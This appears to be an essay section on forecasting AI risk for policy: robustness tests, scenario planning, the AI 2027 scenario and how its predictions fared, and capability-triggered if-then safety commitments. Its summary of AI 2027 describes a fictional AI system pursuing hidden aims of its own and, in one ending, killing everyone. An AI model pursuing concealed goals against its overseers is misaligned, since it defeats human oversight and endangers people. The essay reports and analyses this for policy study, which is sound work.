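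In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They instead recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

This test is harder to pass than minimax regret. Preparing fails it in the example, because it leaves the country £10–15 billion a year worse off if the danger never comes. Better security for hospital computers might pass, since ordinary criminals attack hospitals too. Suppose a security programme is better than leaving companies alone by £2 billion in the slow future, £3 billion in the fast and safe one, and £30 billion in the dangerous one. People who disagree completely about the risk should all prefer the programme to doing nothing.

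It would still leave a loss of £170 billion in the dangerous future. One reader of the essay asked whether governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies help if the risk is high. Policies that pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test are a good place to start, but a government needs some idea of how likely the danger is before it can decide whether to go further.

### Scenarios at Shell and in government

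Scenario planners consider only a few futures and describe each in detail. Herman Kahn developed the technique at RAND in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and the oil company Shell took it up around 1970. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's work, wrote about it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. His team asked what the oil-producing countries would want and saw that they had good reasons to limit production, so the cheap and growing supplies that Shell's managers expected were unlikely to last.

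When Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973 and prices rose steeply, Shell's managers had already thought about a similar future. Wack believed this helped the company adapt. He was judging his own work, though, and he admitted that most of the company hadn't acted on the scenarios before the crisis.

The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 as part of its work on the risks of frontier AI, which began to appear in 2023. The scenarios differ in how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. In one, "AI Disappoints", progress falls short of expectations. Officials can test a policy against all five. For example, a large retraining programme might be essential if AI disrupts the workforce but wasteful if AI disappoints. The office attached no probabilities to the scenarios, which avoids false precision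 but may lead readers to treat all five as equally likely.

### The story of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a single story with dated events and two endings. They said that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and began again.

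In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. China merges its AI projects in 2026 and steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. By March OpenBrain has AI that codes better than any person, and by September it has AI that outperforms its human researchers. The staff then find evidence that the newest system is pursuing aims of its own. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it while China is only slightly behind.

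In one ending the committee carries on, and a later AI system kills everyone. In the other it slows down and switches to systems that people can monitor. Humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

The authors didn't expect events to follow this story closely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they chose what seemed most likely on the large questions, such as timing and whether AI would have the wrong aims. They then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely, such as the particular aims the AI develops, which they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, another author, put the story's pace at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which means about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

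### How people read the date

About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. Most forecasters don't reach anyone with the power to act on their work, but his reading it isn't evidence that he decided anything differently.

Many people took the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firm date. Ross Douthat, host of the *New York Times* podcast *Interesting Times*, introduced Kokotajlo's forecast as suggesting that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published later dates, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described them as "backpedaling" from a prediction that fully autonomous coding was likely by 2027.

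*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by AI Futures Project, lists several newspapers that made errors of this kind. Some compared the forecasters' old most likely year with their new median. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027 when his median was already 2028, so a reporter who compared 2027 with his new median would have overstated the shift in his forecast by about a year. AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame because it hadn't displayed the old medians prominently.

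The authors' dates did move a long way. These are their medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

By November 2026 the whole group gave a 35–65% chance of such AI before 2028. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the group's models before publication and expected slower progress. FutureSearch noted that the group drifted towards this view during 2025 and then "snapped back".

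### How the early steps turned out

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and in August it added results for the first half of 2026.

| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18bn a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20bn |
| A company is worth $500bn in June 2025 | October 2025 |
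| AI personal assistants struggle to find users in 2025 | They did |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of rivals | 0–2 months among the top US companies |
| AI automates much coding in early 2026 | Largely accurate, in the authors' judgement |
| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| The leading company can keep out organised cybercriminals | Probably not: AI agents could still defeat Anthropic's and OpenAI's security |

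China's merger of its AI projects doesn't seem to have happened. *MIT Technology Review* also checked the scenario and, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), found its figures for revenue, data-centre spending, power use, coding and hacking largely correct, but its predictions about society, the economy and regulation badly wrong. This is a much better record than one would expect from what the linguist Emily Bender called "Big Tech fan fiction", although the scenario was mostly right where its authors could extend a trend.

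The authors also tried to measure how fast events were moving compared with the story. In February they estimated about 65% of the story's pace, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging within each category first gives 58–66%. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI had sped up software research by only 17% of the amount they had predicted. One of them replied to the critic that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projection.

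The consultant Johannes Haus, an outsider, divided the scenario into 66 testable claims and estimated that events were moving at about 70% of the scenario's pace, so the authors don't seem to have graded themselves generously. Small differences in pace can shift dates a great deal. A step due 24 months after publication would arrive in April 2027 at full pace, around the end of June 2027 at 90%, and in May 2028 at 65%. AI's effect on research had looked far behind the scenario, but in November Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead.

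### What a story adds to a probability

*AI 2027* describes who might have to decide what, and in which order, details missing from a forecast like "a 30% chance of AGI by 2030". In its story, a few executives and officials might have to choose within weeks whether to shut down their best system while a rival catches up. Readers can ask now who would make that decision and what evidence they would need. They can also check the story's early steps against events long before the ending.

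Adding details to a story makes it less likely but more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, which can't be right, because any future with both events includes a break in relations.

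Suppose a scenario has five main steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five happen is about 33%. If the scenario also requires the AI to have particular aims, and the chance of that is 15%, the overall chance falls to about 5%. A planner can therefore look for precautions that would still help if a detail changed. Protecting AI models from theft is worthwhile whether the thief works for China or a criminal gang, but a plan that relies on the AI having one particular aim will probably fail.

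A vivid story can also alarm people without leading them to do anything. Douthat had about two hours of dark thoughts after reading *AI 2027*. He said he then set it aside because his job required him to care about tariffs and the new pope, and his children needed him.

The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, offers a plan for readers to support. According to Axios, the plan is to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo calls it a proposal, not a prediction. Readers who took 2027 as a promise could easily misread 2040 too, as a sign that there is plenty of time.

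### If-then commitments

Companies and governments can tie safeguards to what AI can do, so they don't have to choose a date. Holden Karnofsky (2024) calls such promises if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, then it won't release the model without strong protection against misuse and theft. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it in 2045 can agree to the same commitment. If no such model arrives, the company doesn't have to pay for most of the safeguards.

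AI companies' scaling policies generally tie safeguards to what a model can do. In 2025 Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but its tests could no longer rule that out. The people who write these policies still have to predict which abilities would cause serious harm.

They also need to forecast how fast AI will improve, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company promises not to use any model with a time horizon of 160 hours until it has much better security, which will take 12 months to install. Its best model has a horizon of 20 hours, so three doublings remain. At METR's older pace of one doubling every seven months, the company has 21 months and can wait nine before starting work. At the recent pace of one every 3.6 months, it has less than 11 months and is already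 late. If it waits nine months and the faster pace continues, it will reach the limit about ten months before the security is ready. It will then have to stop using better models or break its promise.

The company can set a warning level at which it starts building. If the limit is T, the safeguard takes b months to build and the horizon doubles every d months, then

warning level = T / 2^(b/d)

If the limit is 160 hours and building takes 12 months, the warning level is about 49 hours at the slower pace and 16 hours at the faster one. The warning level has to be lower still if tests are infrequent. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, called for tests at least every three months, and at the faster pace a horizon grows by almost 80% in that time.

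Forecasts over a few months are easier to check than forecasts of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because a forecaster can build a track record on them. But benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well AI does real work, so a company that installs safeguards when a model reaches a certain score could install them too early or too late.

Even short-range forecasts can fail badly, as the August model by Lifland and colleagues did within three months. If AI is speeding up AI research, past doubling times will be least reliable when companies are approaching the most dangerous thresholds.

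A company can depend less on these forecasts by preparing safeguards that it can switch on quickly. If the security measures in the example took one month to install instead of 12, the warning level would be about 145 hours at the slower pace and 132 hours at the faster one. People who disagreed about the pace of AI would then have little reason to disagree about when to start.
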